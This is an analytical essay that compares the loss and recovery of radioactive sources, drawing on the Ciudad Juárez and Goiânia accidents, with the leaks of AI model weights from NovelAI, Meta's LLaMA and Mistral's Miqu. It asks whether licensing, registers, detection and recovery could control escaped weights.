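# What lost radioactive sources can teach about tracking leaked AI model weights

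## Radioactive sources, model weights and control by possession

Hospitals, factories and construction firms use small capsules of radioactive material to treat cancer, sterilise equipment and inspect welds. People have been losing, stealing and abandoning these capsules for decades, sometimes with fatal results, and governments have responded with licences, registers, radiation detectors and recovery programmes. These measures are a form of control by possession, in which the state decides who may hold something dangerous, tracks who has it, and tries to recover it when it goes missing.

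AI model weights are also hard to govern once they leave their developer's control. The weights are a file of learned numbers, and anyone who has the file, ordinary software and enough computing hardware can run the model without asking the developer. Copies of many such files are already on private computers around the world. The question is whether control by possession can work once ordinary people have copies. The record of lost radioactive sources gives some evidence, though a file is very different from a capsule.

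### Sealed sources and how to measure them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes safety standards that many national radiation regulators adopt. Its *Revision of the Code of Conduct* (2003) defines a radioactive source as radioactive material permanently sealed in a capsule or bonded into a solid. To someone who doesn't know what it is, a source usually looks like a harmless piece of metal, according to the IAEA's *Disused sources*. The source in a cancer-treatment machine is a cylinder a few centimetres across, and the one in a camera for inspecting welds is narrower than a fingertip. Most of the weight of these machines is shielding.

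Sources are common. Road builders use them to measure moisture in soil, oil companies lower them into wells to map the rock, and sterilisation plants use very large ones to kill microbes on medical supplies. In the United States alone about 1,400 licensees hold more than 77,000 sources in the two most dangerous classes, by the count in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Protection and Security of Radiation Sources* of October 2024. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator.)

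The strength of a radioactive source is its activity, the number of its atoms that decay each second. One becquerel is one decay per second, which is so small that regulators work in terabecquerels (TBq), each a trillion becquerels. Older documents use the curie, which equals 37 billion becquerels. In December 2013, thieves near Mexico City hijacked a lorry carrying a cobalt-60 source from a hospital. The National Academies' *Radioactive Source Uses, Risks, and Control* gives the source's activity as about 1,800 curies, or roughly 70 TBq.

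Activity falls with time at a rate that depends only on the isotope, the particular variety of the element in the capsule. The half-life is the time in which half the activity disappears. If a source starts with activity A₀ and has half-life T, then after a time t its activity is

A(t) = A₀ × (1/2)^(t/T)

The iridium-192 in weld-inspection cameras has a half-life of 74 days, and operators replace it every three or four months. After a year, about 3 per cent of its activity remains. Caesium-137, which hospitals have used to irradiate blood and tumours, has a half-life of 30.17 years and keeps about 98 per cent of its activity after a year.

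Regulators also need to know how much activity is dangerous. The IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* (2005) ranks sources in five categories, with Category 1 the most dangerous. For each isotope, the agency calculates a "D-value", the activity at which an uncontrolled source could cause severe direct injury such as burns or radiation sickness. Category 3 begins at the D-value, Category 2 at ten times that figure and Category 1 at a thousand times. The table gives the thresholds for caesium-137. Its descriptions of harm and typical uses follow the NRC's *Categories of radiation sources*.

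| Category | Harm from an unshielded source | Typical uses | Caesium-137 activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Permanent injury after a few minutes' handling; death likely after minutes to an hour close by | Cancer-treatment machines, large irradiators | 100 TBq or more |
| 2 | Permanent injury after minutes to hours; death possible after hours to days | Weld inspection, some cancer treatment inside the body | 1 to 100 TBq |
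| 3 | Permanent injury after some hours; death possible but unlikely after days to weeks | Fixed industrial gauges, oil-well surveying | 0.1 to 1 TBq |
| 4 | Temporary injury possible, though unlikely, after many weeks | Portable gauges, static eliminators | Below 0.1 TBq |
| 5 | No permanent injury | X-ray fluorescence devices | Lower still |

The threshold for Category 1 is a thousand times the threshold for Category 3, so a source that starts at the Category 1 threshold takes about ten half-lives to decay below the Category 3 threshold. That takes two years for iridium-192 and three centuries for caesium-137.

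The ranking measures the harm a source can do to someone nearby. The IAEA acknowledges that it does not fully account for the contamination when an accident or attack spreads the source's contents, so two sources in the same category can contaminate very different areas. Caesium-137, for example, often comes as a salt powder, which disperses far more easily than the solid metal pellets of cobalt-60.

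### How a source becomes an orphan

An orphan source is a radioactive source under no regulatory control, because someone lost, stole or abandoned it, passed it on without permission, or never registered it. The IAEA's *National Strategy for Regaining Control over Orphan Sources* describes how an industrial source usually becomes orphaned. A plant stops using it and puts it in storage, since disposal is expensive or there is nowhere legal to send it. The staff who can identify it leave. The firm goes bankrupt or changes hands, and a demolition crew or scrap dealer eventually takes the source away.

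Delhi University bought a research irradiator in 1968 and stopped using it in 1985. For the next 25 years it was a disused source, meaning that it had an owner but no longer served its licensed purpose. It sat in storage at the chemistry department until February 2010, when the university auctioned it to the Mayapuri scrap market in breach of India's radiation rules. Workers there took it apart without knowing what it was. According to the National Academies, seven people received substantial radiation doses and one of them died. The much larger disaster at Goiânia in Brazil in 1987 also began with a machine that its owners had left behind.

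Thieves sometimes take sources, though often by mistake. The Mexican hijackers wanted the lorry. Others want the scrap metal, and the IAEA's *Strengthening control over radioactive sources in authorized use* (2004) adds that people overestimate what a source is worth because they see how carefully its owners treat it. The agency attributes most past losses to negligence but warns that deliberate losses have become more likely. So the typical holder of an orphan source has been someone who did not know what it was and would have been glad to be rid of it.

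### What model weights are and what it takes to run them

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Using the finished weights costs very little by comparison. According to RAND (2024), a US research institute that studied how to protect weights from theft, a person who has the weights still needs computing hardware and the model's architecture, which is the plan by which the numbers combine. A capable engineer may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Meta supplies the code for running its Llama models along with the weights, so people who download those models don't need to infer it.

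The size of the file follows from simple arithmetic:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A connection of 100 megabits per second can transfer that in a little over three hours. RAND expected the most advanced models to reach terabytes in size. Each terabyte would take about 22 hours at the same speed, which is slow but feasible.

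Users can also shrink the file by quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, in about 4 bits instead of 16. In one popular compressed format, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 42 gigabytes, according to SitePoint, a site for software developers. A file of that size downloads in under an hour. How much quality the model loses depends on the method and the task. *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs* (2025) reports that common methods cut memory use by a factor of four to eight with little damage. A compressed copy is a new file that differs from the original in nearly every byte. It is the simplest example of a derivative, a model made from another model's weights by compressing them, training them further or merging them with the weights of a second model.

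Hardware limits who can run a model less than one might expect. Compressed models of around 30 billion parameters fit on a single consumer graphics card. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026) describes a whole system of compressed models running on a desktop computer with a gaming graphics card, although its formal tests used university machines and the two setups had not yet been compared systematically. Larger models need more powerful hardware. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026), a test of models for writing software, used a heavily compressed version of the Chinese model Kimi-K2.5 that still took up 480 gigabytes. It ran at 17 tokens (roughly 13 words) a second on a machine with a list price above 75,000 Australian dollars. The same class of machine cost about 30 US dollars an hour to rent.

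At that rental price, one person with a credit card can rent enough hardware to put questions to the model for an afternoon. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) claims that misuse of the largest downloadable models remains mainly a concern with well-resourced actors, because serving and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and skill. This seems right for retraining a model or serving thousands of users, but not for one person's brief use.

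### Leak, theft and publication

Most people who use an AI model send requests to the developer's servers, where the weights stay. The developer can watch for abuse, refuse to answer or close an account. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without these controls. They can also retrain it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and pass on the altered version.

Model weights can leave the developer's sole possession through publication, a leak or theft. In publication, the developer deliberately posts the file for anyone to download, making the model open-weight. In a leak, someone authorized to hold the weights lets them spread further than the developer agreed to. In a theft, an outsider or an employee takes a copy without permission. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The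 clearer case is Meta's LLaMA in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft up to December 2025, though a careful thief would keep the theft secret.

Developers of open-weight models invite people to download them, whereas stealing model weights is a crime. This makes little difference to how copies can spread. Each copy is complete and works without the developer's servers, and making another takes only storage and bandwidth. A thief may keep the file private, as a foreign intelligence service might well prefer to do. But if the thief or anyone who later gets a copy puts it online, strangers can download it just as they would a published model.

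"Escaped weights" here means all weights that circulate outside their developer's control, whether after a leak, a theft or a publication that the developer came to regret. Hosts, the platforms and cloud companies that store models for download or run them for customers, can remove a file from their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this deters casual users, but removal doesn't affect copies that people have already saved. Tse and colleagues call release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again. RAND excluded published models from its study, reasoning that guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can get another.

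### Control in five steps

Governments had to think about recovery early on with radioactive sources, since many sources were in use before any regulator existed to license them. The agreed international approach is in the IAEA's *Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources*, which the agency's board approved in September 2003. The Code is not legally binding. It covers Categories 1 to 3, and its provisions on possession come down to five steps:

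1. License the holder. Anyone who wants a source applies to a regulator, which can attach conditions to the permission and later withdraw it.
2. Record the item. Each country keeps a national register that lists, at a minimum, its Category 1 and 2 sources.
3. Notice the loss. Holders check their stock regularly and promptly report anything missing.
4. Find it. The state arranges for searches, and encourages scrap recyclers and customs posts to monitor for sources that nobody has reported.
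5. Take it back. The state has people and plans ready to recover an orphan source and return it to proper control.

In the United States, a national database tracks each Category 1 and 2 source from manufacture or import to disposal or export. A licensee can check that a buyer has permission before handing a source over, and a branch of the Department of Energy collects sources that their owners no longer want.

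The first three steps depend on one another, since people can't report the loss of something they didn't know they had. The fourth can work without them, because a detector at a scrapyard gate responds to a source whether or not it is registered.

For weights, the same steps would require permission to hold a given model, a record of who has it, a duty to report an escape, a way to recognise copies on other people's machines, and a way to make the holders give them up. The first step has already failed for escaped weights, as it has for orphan sources such as the one that reached unlicensed scrap dealers in Mayapuri. In both cases, control then depends on how much the remaining steps can do about holders whom no regulator approved.

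Radioactive sources differ from model weights in two ways. A source is a single object, so the hospital no longer has it once it is stolen, and the thief no longer has it once the police recover it. Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, and every copy can be used to make more identical ones. A source also emits radiation, which a detector can pick up through the side of a lorry unless the shielding is thick enough. Weights emit nothing, and 140 gigabytes of them take up the same disk space as 140 gigabytes of video.

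## Two lost sources: Ciudad Juárez and Goiânia

Two accidents in the 1980s show how the five steps fail in practice, and what a search can still achieve afterwards. Each began with a cancer-treatment machine that stood idle on a private clinic's premises. In Ciudad Juárez, across the Mexican border from El Paso, Texas, cobalt-60 from one machine ended up in steel sold in two countries. In Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about a million people, friends and relatives passed around glowing caesium-137 powder from the other machine, and four people died.

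### Ciudad Juárez: six years in a warehouse

Methodist Hospital in Lubbock, Texas, bought the Juárez machine new and sold it in 1977 to an equipment dealer in Fort Worth. That October the dealer sold it for about $16,000 to a doctor at the Centro Médico de Especialidades, a private clinic in Juárez. According to the NRC's *Contaminated Mexican Steel Incident*, everyone involved followed the American rules, including those on export. The export declaration listed the source's activity as 1,003 curies, or about 37 TBq. The dealer could not tell the buyer the source's serial number because the hospital had never passed on the manufacturer's certificate.

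Before the machine arrived, the clinic asked the Mexican authorities about a licence and was told how to get one. It apparently went no further, and put the machine in a warehouse. IPS's *MEXICO* (2011), a news agency's report on radiation control in the country, describes the machine as smuggled. This can be true even though the export was lawful, because the machine may have entered Mexico without the permit it needed there. Licensing failed because the machine could be exported lawfully even though no regulator had approved the clinic to hold the source.

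The machine stayed in the warehouse for six years. In October 1982 the manufacturer warned that metal fatigue could make the heavy arm on machines of this model fall, and recommended scrapping them. The fault did not involve the radioactive source, and the machine in Juárez stayed where it was for another year. The Mexican authorities had known since 1977 that the clinic wanted such a machine, but the NRC describes no further contact between them and the clinic.

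Around November 1983 an electrician from the clinic and some others took the machine apart and loaded pieces of it into a pickup truck. One of them deliberately broke open the source capsule, which was about two centimetres across and held some 6,000 cobalt pellets, each a millimetre long and wide. The source had decayed to about 400 curies (15 TBq) during its years in storage. On 6 December the group sold the pieces to a scrapyard called Yonke Fénix for ten dollars, according to *Contaminated Rebar from Juarez*, an account by the American research consortium Oak Ridge Associated Universities (ORAU).

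About 1,000 pellets stayed in the bed of the truck. The driver parked it on a residential street, the battery died, and the truck stood there for seven weeks. Neighbours gathered around it to talk, and children held a tea party inside. Investigators later measured up to 50 roentgens an hour at a metre from the truck, which is roughly half a sievert an hour. The sievert measures radiation dose by its likely harm to the body. The annual limit for a radiation worker was 0.05 sieverts, so someone standing where the reading was highest would have reached it in about six minutes.

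Cobalt is magnetic, so the scrapyard's magnetic crane picked up pellets and scattered them around the yard. Others fell onto streets and highways from open lorries carrying scrap. On 10 December two foundries began melting the rest. Aceros de Chihuahua made reinforcing bars for concrete, and a Juárez foundry owned by the American company Falcon Products made cast-iron bases for restaurant tables. Both shipped their products to the United States. Nobody at the scrapyard or the foundries knew that the metal was radioactive.

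### A wrong turn at Los Alamos

On 16 January 1984 a lorry delivering reinforcing bars in New Mexico took a wrong turn and drove past a roadside radiation monitor at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The monitor triggered a camera, and the photograph led staff to a steel company in Albuquerque. Within two days state officials had traced the steel to Aceros de Chihuahua. Customs officers held five more lorryloads at El Paso. On 19 January Texas officials telephoned the Mexican government.

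The NRC's chronology contains no earlier report of a missing source. The loss had gone completely unnoticed, and nobody was looking for cobalt when the alarm went off. The lorry would have missed the monitor if it had taken the correct route. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's encyclopaedia, JAEA (1999), stresses that without the alarm the public would have gone on receiving radiation without knowing it.

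Investigators then worked backwards from the steel, which contained cobalt-60 and no other radioactive material. That pointed to a commercial sealed source. They first suspected an industrial gauge, because of an earlier incident at an American mill, but a Mexican team then found pellets at the scrapyard and traced them to the clinic. Sales papers led from there to Fort Worth and Lubbock. The company that had taken over the manufacturer's business supplied the original weight of cobalt, from which Texas officials calculated the number of pellets. These records had been in several offices for years without alerting anyone to a problem, and became useful once investigators had a pellet to trace.

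Other officials traced the steel forwards from the foundries. State governments obtained customer lists from Aceros de Chihuahua's four American distributors, visited the buyers and quarantined the contaminated bars they found. Most of the bars had not yet reached a building site, but in Arizona officials identified 66 structures that contained them. Workers removed the bars from 40 of these. The bars in the other structures stayed in place, as did some in Nevada, and the NRC considered the remaining exposure unlikely to matter.

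Between 500 and 931 tons of contaminated steel bars entered the United States. The NRC thinks the lower figure is more likely, because brokers and their customers reported some of the same steel twice. About 1,500 tons went back to Mexico, more than had arrived contaminated, because officials often returned whole bundles without separating the clean bars from the contaminated ones. About 31 tons remained in structures. Arizona estimated that another five tons were unaccounted for, but the NRC had little confidence in that figure.

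The table bases had spread more widely. Falcon believed that few had reached customers. That changed on 30 January, when an Illinois state trooper with a radiation detector in his patrol car stopped a lorry carrying some of them on a toll road. The company then produced a computer list showing that it had sent 33,000 castings to 1,400 customers since 10 December. The NRC sorted the list by state and asked officials across the country to check the castings. It instructed inspectors to telephone each customer, open boxes if necessary, and hold a meter against the whole surface of each base. If a customer had resold the bases, inspectors were to trace them to the next buyer.

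About 2,500 of the castings, or roughly one in thirteen, were contaminated, and inspectors found them in 40 states. Falcon collected and replaced them, so its customers had little reason to hide them. Searching for both the tables and the bars cost state and local authorities about $233,000, including nearly eight staff-years of professional work.

The search was harder in Mexico. Early surveys found 62 pellets in Juárez and along the roads the scrap lorries had used. In late February, five weeks after the alarm at Los Alamos, a New Mexico official wrote that about 100 of the original 400 curies were still missing. In March an American aerial survey found 21 contaminated places in Juárez and along the road to Chihuahua, and Mexican teams then cleaned them up. Time's *Aftermath of a Nuclear Spill* reported that about 3,500 tons of the contaminated steel had stayed in Mexico, where officials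 had so far found 30 to 40 houses built with it. The NRC's report mainly concerns the United States, so the thorough recovery it describes covers only about an eighth of the steel.

The exposures were also unequal. The NRC calculated that a waiter who worked around one of the most radioactive tables for a month might have received about as much radiation as people get from natural sources in a year. According to JAEA, seven people in Mexico received between 3 and 7 sieverts, and another 73 received between 0.25 and 3. Nobody died at the time. GEOTRACES's *Bordering the Future* (2020) says a scrapyard worker later died of a rare bone cancer, although one case can't establish that the cobalt caused it.

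### Goiânia: a licensed machine in an empty clinic

In Brazil, the first two steps had worked. In June 1971, the National Nuclear Energy Commission (CNEN) approved the import of a caesium-137 source for the Instituto Goiano de Radioterapia, a private clinic in Goiânia. The clinic's licence made a physicist and a physician jointly responsible for the source and required them to report any significant change. CNEN therefore knew who held the source and where it was supposed to be.

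Around the end of 1985 the clinic moved to new premises. It took a cobalt-60 machine but left the caesium machine behind, amid a dispute over who owned the contents of the old building. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) records that CNEN did not receive the notification the licence required. A demolition crew pulled down most of the building but left the treatment rooms standing, and vagrants apparently slept in them.

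An inspection might have revealed the move, but CNEN mainly issued licences. The duty to inspect medical facilities had passed from the federal health ministry to the states, which carried it out to varying degrees. CNEN relied on the clinic to report the change. The source stood unguarded for nearly two years while official records still listed it with a licensed holder.

### From 13 to 29 September 1987

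Two men had heard rumours of valuable equipment in the old clinic. By 13 September 1987 they had prised out the part of the machine that held the source, and they took it by wheelbarrow to one man's house. Both vomited that day and blamed something they had eaten. On 15 September one of them saw a doctor, who diagnosed an allergic reaction to bad food.

The capsule held 93 grams of caesium chloride, a salt that scatters easily. Its activity was 50.9 TBq, which would put it in Category 2 of the IAEA's current ranking. On 18 September the man who had it at home pushed a screwdriver through the capsule's thin metal window and scooped out some of the salt. He thought it might be gunpowder and tried to light it. He sold the pieces that day to the manager of a nearby junkyard.

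The junkyard manager noticed the capsule glowing blue in the dark. He thought the material might be precious or even supernatural and took it into his house, where neighbours and relatives came to see it over the next three days. On 21 September a friend dug out fragments the size of rice grains, gave some to his brother and took others home. The manager gave fragments to his own family. Several people rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter. On 24 September the manager's brother took some of the material home and put it on the table during a meal, and his six-year-old daughter handled it while she ate.

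Meanwhile, two junkyard employees worked to extract the lead from the pieces, and on 25 September the manager sold the lead and what remained of the source to another yard. The next day, a worker from a third junkyard went back to the old clinic and collected the machine's shielding, which weighed about 300 kilograms. The people involved thought the machine was scrap and the powder was a curiosity, so each sale or gift made sense to them.

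The manager's wife, whom Bennington-Castro names in History.com as Maria Gabriela Ferreira, realised before any official did that the powder was making her relatives and neighbours ill. On 28 September she and one of her husband's employees went to the yard that had bought the remains, put them in a bag and took them by bus to the city's public health department. She told the doctor there that it was killing her family. The employee had carried the bag on his shoulder and received a serious radiation burn.

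The doctor left the bag on his desk for a while, then grew worried and moved it to a chair in the courtyard. Ferreira and the employee went to a health centre, where staff thought they had a tropical disease. Several other victims had already received similar diagnoses, but one doctor at the Tropical Diseases Hospital had begun to suspect radiation. He and two colleagues arranged for a visiting physicist to look at the bag.

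On the morning of 29 September the physicist borrowed a radiation meter from the local office of a state company that prospected for uranium. He switched it on well before he reached the health department, and the needle went to the end of the scale whichever way he pointed it. He assumed the meter was broken and went back for another. When he arrived with the replacement, the fire brigade was about to pick up the source and throw it into a river. He stopped them, cleared the building and visited the first junkyard, where the meter again went off the scale. State officials had to be persuaded that the danger was real, but by three that afternoon he and others had contacted CNEN.

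### Finding the powder

The bag contained less than a tenth of the source's activity. Ferreira had revealed the accident, but most of the caesium was already in houses, yards and people's bodies. On 30 September, CNEN staff lowered a section of sewer pipe over the bag and the chair it was on, then filled the pipe with concrete.

The search for the rest drew on experience from Juárez. The deputy coordinator of CNEN's response had read a report on the Mexican accident and recommended surveying the contamination thoroughly before any clean-up began. Teams on foot identified seven main sites by 3 October. A helicopter with radiation detectors then covered all 67 square kilometres of the city's built-up area in two days and found only one more. Radiation from the strongest sites could mask weaker ones in the aerial survey, so CNEN also put detectors in cars and drove more than 2,000 kilometres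 of road, about 80 per cent of the city's network.

Investigators got some of their most useful information by asking patients and residents who had visited them and where they had gone. The answers helped them find 42 less contaminated sites inside and outside the city. Bundles of waste paper from the junkyards had even gone to other towns for recycling. The IAEA warns against underestimating this questioning, because survey teams learned from it where to take their instruments.

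Staff checked roughly 112,000 people for contamination in the city's Olympic stadium and elsewhere. About three-quarters of them came voluntarily because they were afraid. Staff found that 249 people were contaminated, including 129 who had caesium inside their bodies. Doctors treated the most seriously affected with Prussian blue, a drug that speeds the excretion of caesium.

Four people died within four weeks of entering hospital: Ferreira, her six-year-old niece and the two employees who had worked on the lead. Their estimated doses ranged from 4.5 to 6 grays (for gamma rays, one gray is equivalent to one sievert). Ferreira's husband survived an estimated 7 grays, possibly because he spent more time out of the house and received his dose in separate spells. Exposure in separate spells may also help explain why nobody died at first in Juárez, where people received comparable doses, some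 of them near a truck that stood in the street for weeks.

Eighty-five houses had significant contamination, and the authorities evacuated 200 people from 41 of them. Workers demolished seven houses, dug up gardens and cleaned about 50 vehicles. More than 700 people took part in the response, according to *Radiation sources*, a summary in the IAEA's bulletin. They finished cleaning up the main sites just before Christmas and the surrounding areas in March 1988.

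The clean-up produced 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste, over 100 million times the volume of the salt in the capsule. The volume was so large partly because the salt dissolved in the rain, dried into dust and blew onto roofs. The IAEA attributes it to the strict limits that the authorities chose under political and public pressure. Their first limits for evacuating and closing off areas were about a tenth of the lowest levels that international guidance recommended. The IAEA's *Goiânia's Legacy Two Decades On* reported that the waste would have to stay isolated for 300 years.

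CNEN estimated that the recovered waste and the caesium accounted for at the Rio de Janeiro hospital that treated the worst cases together contained about 44 of the original 50.9 TBq. The margin of error was wide enough to include the whole source, though newspapers objected that hundreds of curies might still be loose. The IAEA based its assurance that no significant hazard remained mainly on the environmental surveys, not on this estimate.

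### What made recovery possible

A Texas hospital and a Brazilian clinic had acquired the two sources lawfully. Control lapsed later, when the Texas machine crossed into Mexico and the Brazilian clinic moved premises. Like the scrap workers in Mayapuri, the people who then took the machines apart did not know what they had, and they spread the radioactive material much further than a careful thief would have.

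That ignorance also delayed discovery. Doctors in Goiânia saw the first victim on 15 September, but nobody measured the radiation for another two weeks. In Juárez, heavily exposed people lived beside the truck for weeks, yet the accident was discovered only through a lorryload of steel in another country. Reports from clinics should have revealed both accidents. Instead, the one in Juárez came to light because of a driver's mistake, and the one in Goiânia because a sick woman became suspicious.

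Once officials knew what they were looking for, they made fast progress. In Goiânia they had the seven main sites under control four days after the first measurement. In Juárez they found the contaminated truck ten days after the alarm at Los Alamos. Both sources emitted gamma rays, which common instruments can detect from a distance, and the NRC notes that some other kinds of radiation would have been much harder to find. Companies also had lists of their customers. The people who had the material mostly wanted to be rid of it once they understood what it was, although the physicist in Goiânia had some difficulty persuading the junkyard manager's family and neighbours to leave their homes.

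The searchers also knew how much radioactivity was missing. Breaking the capsules scattered the material without adding to it, so officials could subtract what they had recovered to estimate how much was left to find. Someone searching for copies of model weights cannot do this, because finding one copy does not show how many others exist.

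## How model weights have escaped so far

Takedown notices, letters and company statements record how a few models leaked and how their developers responded, but nobody has a figure for escaped weights comparable to the 50.9 TBq of caesium in Goiânia. Three developers have themselves confirmed a loss: Anlatan, the American company behind the NovelAI writing and image service, in 2022; Meta in 2023; and the French company Mistral AI in 2024.

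### NovelAI's image model

In October 2022 NovelAI publicly explained how it had built a model that draws anime-style pictures. It had started from Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights anyone could download, and trained it further. When the developers asked for the character Hatsune Miku in a red dress, the red tended to spread to her hair and eyes. They reduced this by using the output of the second-to-last layer of the model's text component instead of the last. The company published methods like this one but kept the weights private.

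That autumn, copies of the weights appeared online. In a takedown notice to the code-sharing site GitHub, Anlatan (2022) wrote that one user was distributing its model along with code from a private repository he had no permission to access. This suggests theft rather than a leak by someone authorised to hold the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft, but it deals mainly with general-purpose systems, and NovelAI's model only generated images.

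Anlatan complained to the hosts. On 12 November it sent Google two notices about notebooks on Colab, a service for running code on Google's computers through a web browser. It said people were using the notebooks to distribute the leaked files. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models, includes a notice from NovelAI dated 22 November in its published list, *takedown-notices*. GitHub's copy of the notice it received is dated 30 November. In it Anlatan named a repository whose front page linked to the leaked software, and 23 forks, which are copies made by other users under their own names. GitHub's form required it to identify each fork separately. Anlatan said it had now caught the same user distributing its model twice, and it entered "N/a" where the form asked for his contact details.

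Hobbyists were meanwhile mixing models together, which they could do because so many of them came from Stable Diffusion. Models with a common parent have the same layout, so each number in one file has a counterpart in the other, and a merge can simply average them:

merged weight = a × (weight in model A) + (1 − a) × (weight in model B)

If a is one half, each model contributes half of the result. After three such merges with unrelated models, the first model's share is an eighth.

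People who merged models did not always keep track of which ones they used. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user asked the maker of one model whether it contained the NovelAI weights, because he wanted to avoid building on them by accident. The maker replied that he had not started from the leaked model but might have merged in something that contained it. He couldn't check because he had forgotten which models he used. He promised to avoid leaked material in his next version but said that remaking the current one would cost too much. In another discussion, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* (the Japanese part means "suspected copyright infringement"), a user posted Anlatan's notices to Google as evidence against the publisher of an anime model called Anything V3. Other users dismissed him as a spammer.

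NovelAI meanwhile trained better models. According to the community guide *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, the leaked model was the company's first version, and the third, which has a newer design and higher resolution, dates from November 2023. NovelAI later published the first version's weights for research and personal use, so hobbyists could lawfully get much the same model as the leaked one. The release leaves out some parts, which users can copy from Stable Diffusion.

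### Meta's LLaMA

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023. CyberScoop reported at the time that Meta was offering the weights only to researchers and would approve their applications case by case. The leak came one week after Meta began taking requests. According to *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*, someone posted a torrent of the system on the message board 4chan on 3 March. A torrent lets people download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down. The link spread quickly, and other torrents followed. One person used Meta's own GitHub page to propose adding a torrent link there.

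Futurism's *Loose Lips* says that someone with early access most likely leaked the model, and that Meta did not deny the leak. Meta had taken something like the first step of control by possession by deciding who could have the weights. But checking the approved researchers' computers would not have shown who leaked the model, because the leaker's copy would still be there.

On 20 March, 17 days after the torrent appeared, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to act against a repository that it said was hosting the model or helping people download it. The repository's network of forks contained more than 100 repositories, and Meta alleged that all or most of them infringed its rights to the same extent, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. That count reflects how many GitHub users had copied the page and is a poor measure of how many people had the weights. Some objectors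 argued that copyright does not protect weights because they are the output of a mathematical process and contain no creative expression. The notice could not affect the torrents, which did not depend on GitHub.

In June the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a press release from Hawley's office, summarises their complaint that Meta seemed to have vetted applicants only minimally and that the full model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) lists spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment among the possible harms. The senators asked how Meta had assessed the risks before releasing the model, what it had done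 to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that the model was freely available.

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but restated Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Some of the experts VentureBeat consulted thought the letter threatened open AI development more generally. Six weeks later Meta published a successor, Llama 2. Its licence, dated 18 July, covers the trained weights as well as the code for running and retraining them (Meta, 2023). Some derivatives of the original LLaMA also switched to Llama 2. For example, academic researchers had built the chatbot Vicuna by retraining the original LLaMA, and they built version 1.5 on Llama 2, under the new licence.

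The leaked LLaMA model is now several generations old. In 2026 Meta's developer site lists Llama 3, Llama 4 and a newer family of models called Muse. Critics in 2023 expected the leaked model to produce a flood of personalised spam and phishing messages. It would be hard to work out how much of the spam since then came from LLaMA, because within five months of the leak spammers could download a better model from Meta.

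### Mistral's "Miqu"

At the end of January 2024, a Hugging Face user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b. An anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. People began testing it immediately. In most tests it matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, and on one benchmark only OpenAI's GPT-4 did better.

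Nobody had said where the model came from. Some users guessed that Mistral had posted it deliberately, since the company often released models without any announcement. Within days its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, as VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports. The file was a quantised version of an old model, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer identify its own work. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2 so that the company could start working quickly with a few selected customers.

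NovelAI also took weights that someone else had published, improved them, and lost control of the result. In both cases, the escaped files were easier to use because people already had software for running the parent model and knew how to retrain it.

Mistral does not seem to have tried very hard to get Miqu back. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a Hugging Face discussion where users argued over whether to report the model, one user wrote that the company seemed not to care and suggested contacting it before removing anything. Another user elsewhere on the site thought Mistral could train a better model for less than it would cost to sue everyone who used this one. Mensch had called the model old, so Mistral probably had little left to protect.

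### Holders who knew what they had

The scrap dealers in Juárez and Goiânia handled radioactive material because they thought it was ordinary metal, whereas the people who downloaded these models had looked for them. Many knew that the developer had not authorised the copy, and some tested how good it was. Most of Goiânia's residents wanted officials to take the glowing powder away once they learned what it was, but learning that Miqu came from Mistral gave people another reason to download it.

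A few people refused to use the leaked files. The user who asked about the NovelAI merge wanted to keep them out of his work, and some commenters on Miqu thought using it was wrong. Others pointed out that nobody could safely build a business on a model without a licence. The law and moral scruples probably kept some companies and hobbyists away, but they had no effect on copies held by people willing to break the rules in private.

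The hobbyist who had forgotten what he merged was more like the foundry workers in Chihuahua. He had combined material from several sources without recording where it came from, then passed the product on to people who knew even less. Someone who downloads such a merge may unknowingly hold part of an escaped model, with no equivalent of the radiation monitor that detected the steel.

The leaks also came to light much faster than the radiation accidents did, because the people responsible advertised them. A person who posts a model on 4chan wants others to find it, so three such cases can't show how common secret thefts are.

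### The frontier since Miqu

No leak or theft of a leading company's most advanced weights has become public since then, as of 5 December 2026. How reassuring this is depends on whether the companies would notice a theft and disclose it. The state of their security gives some reason to doubt that they would notice. A later section covers duties to report a theft.

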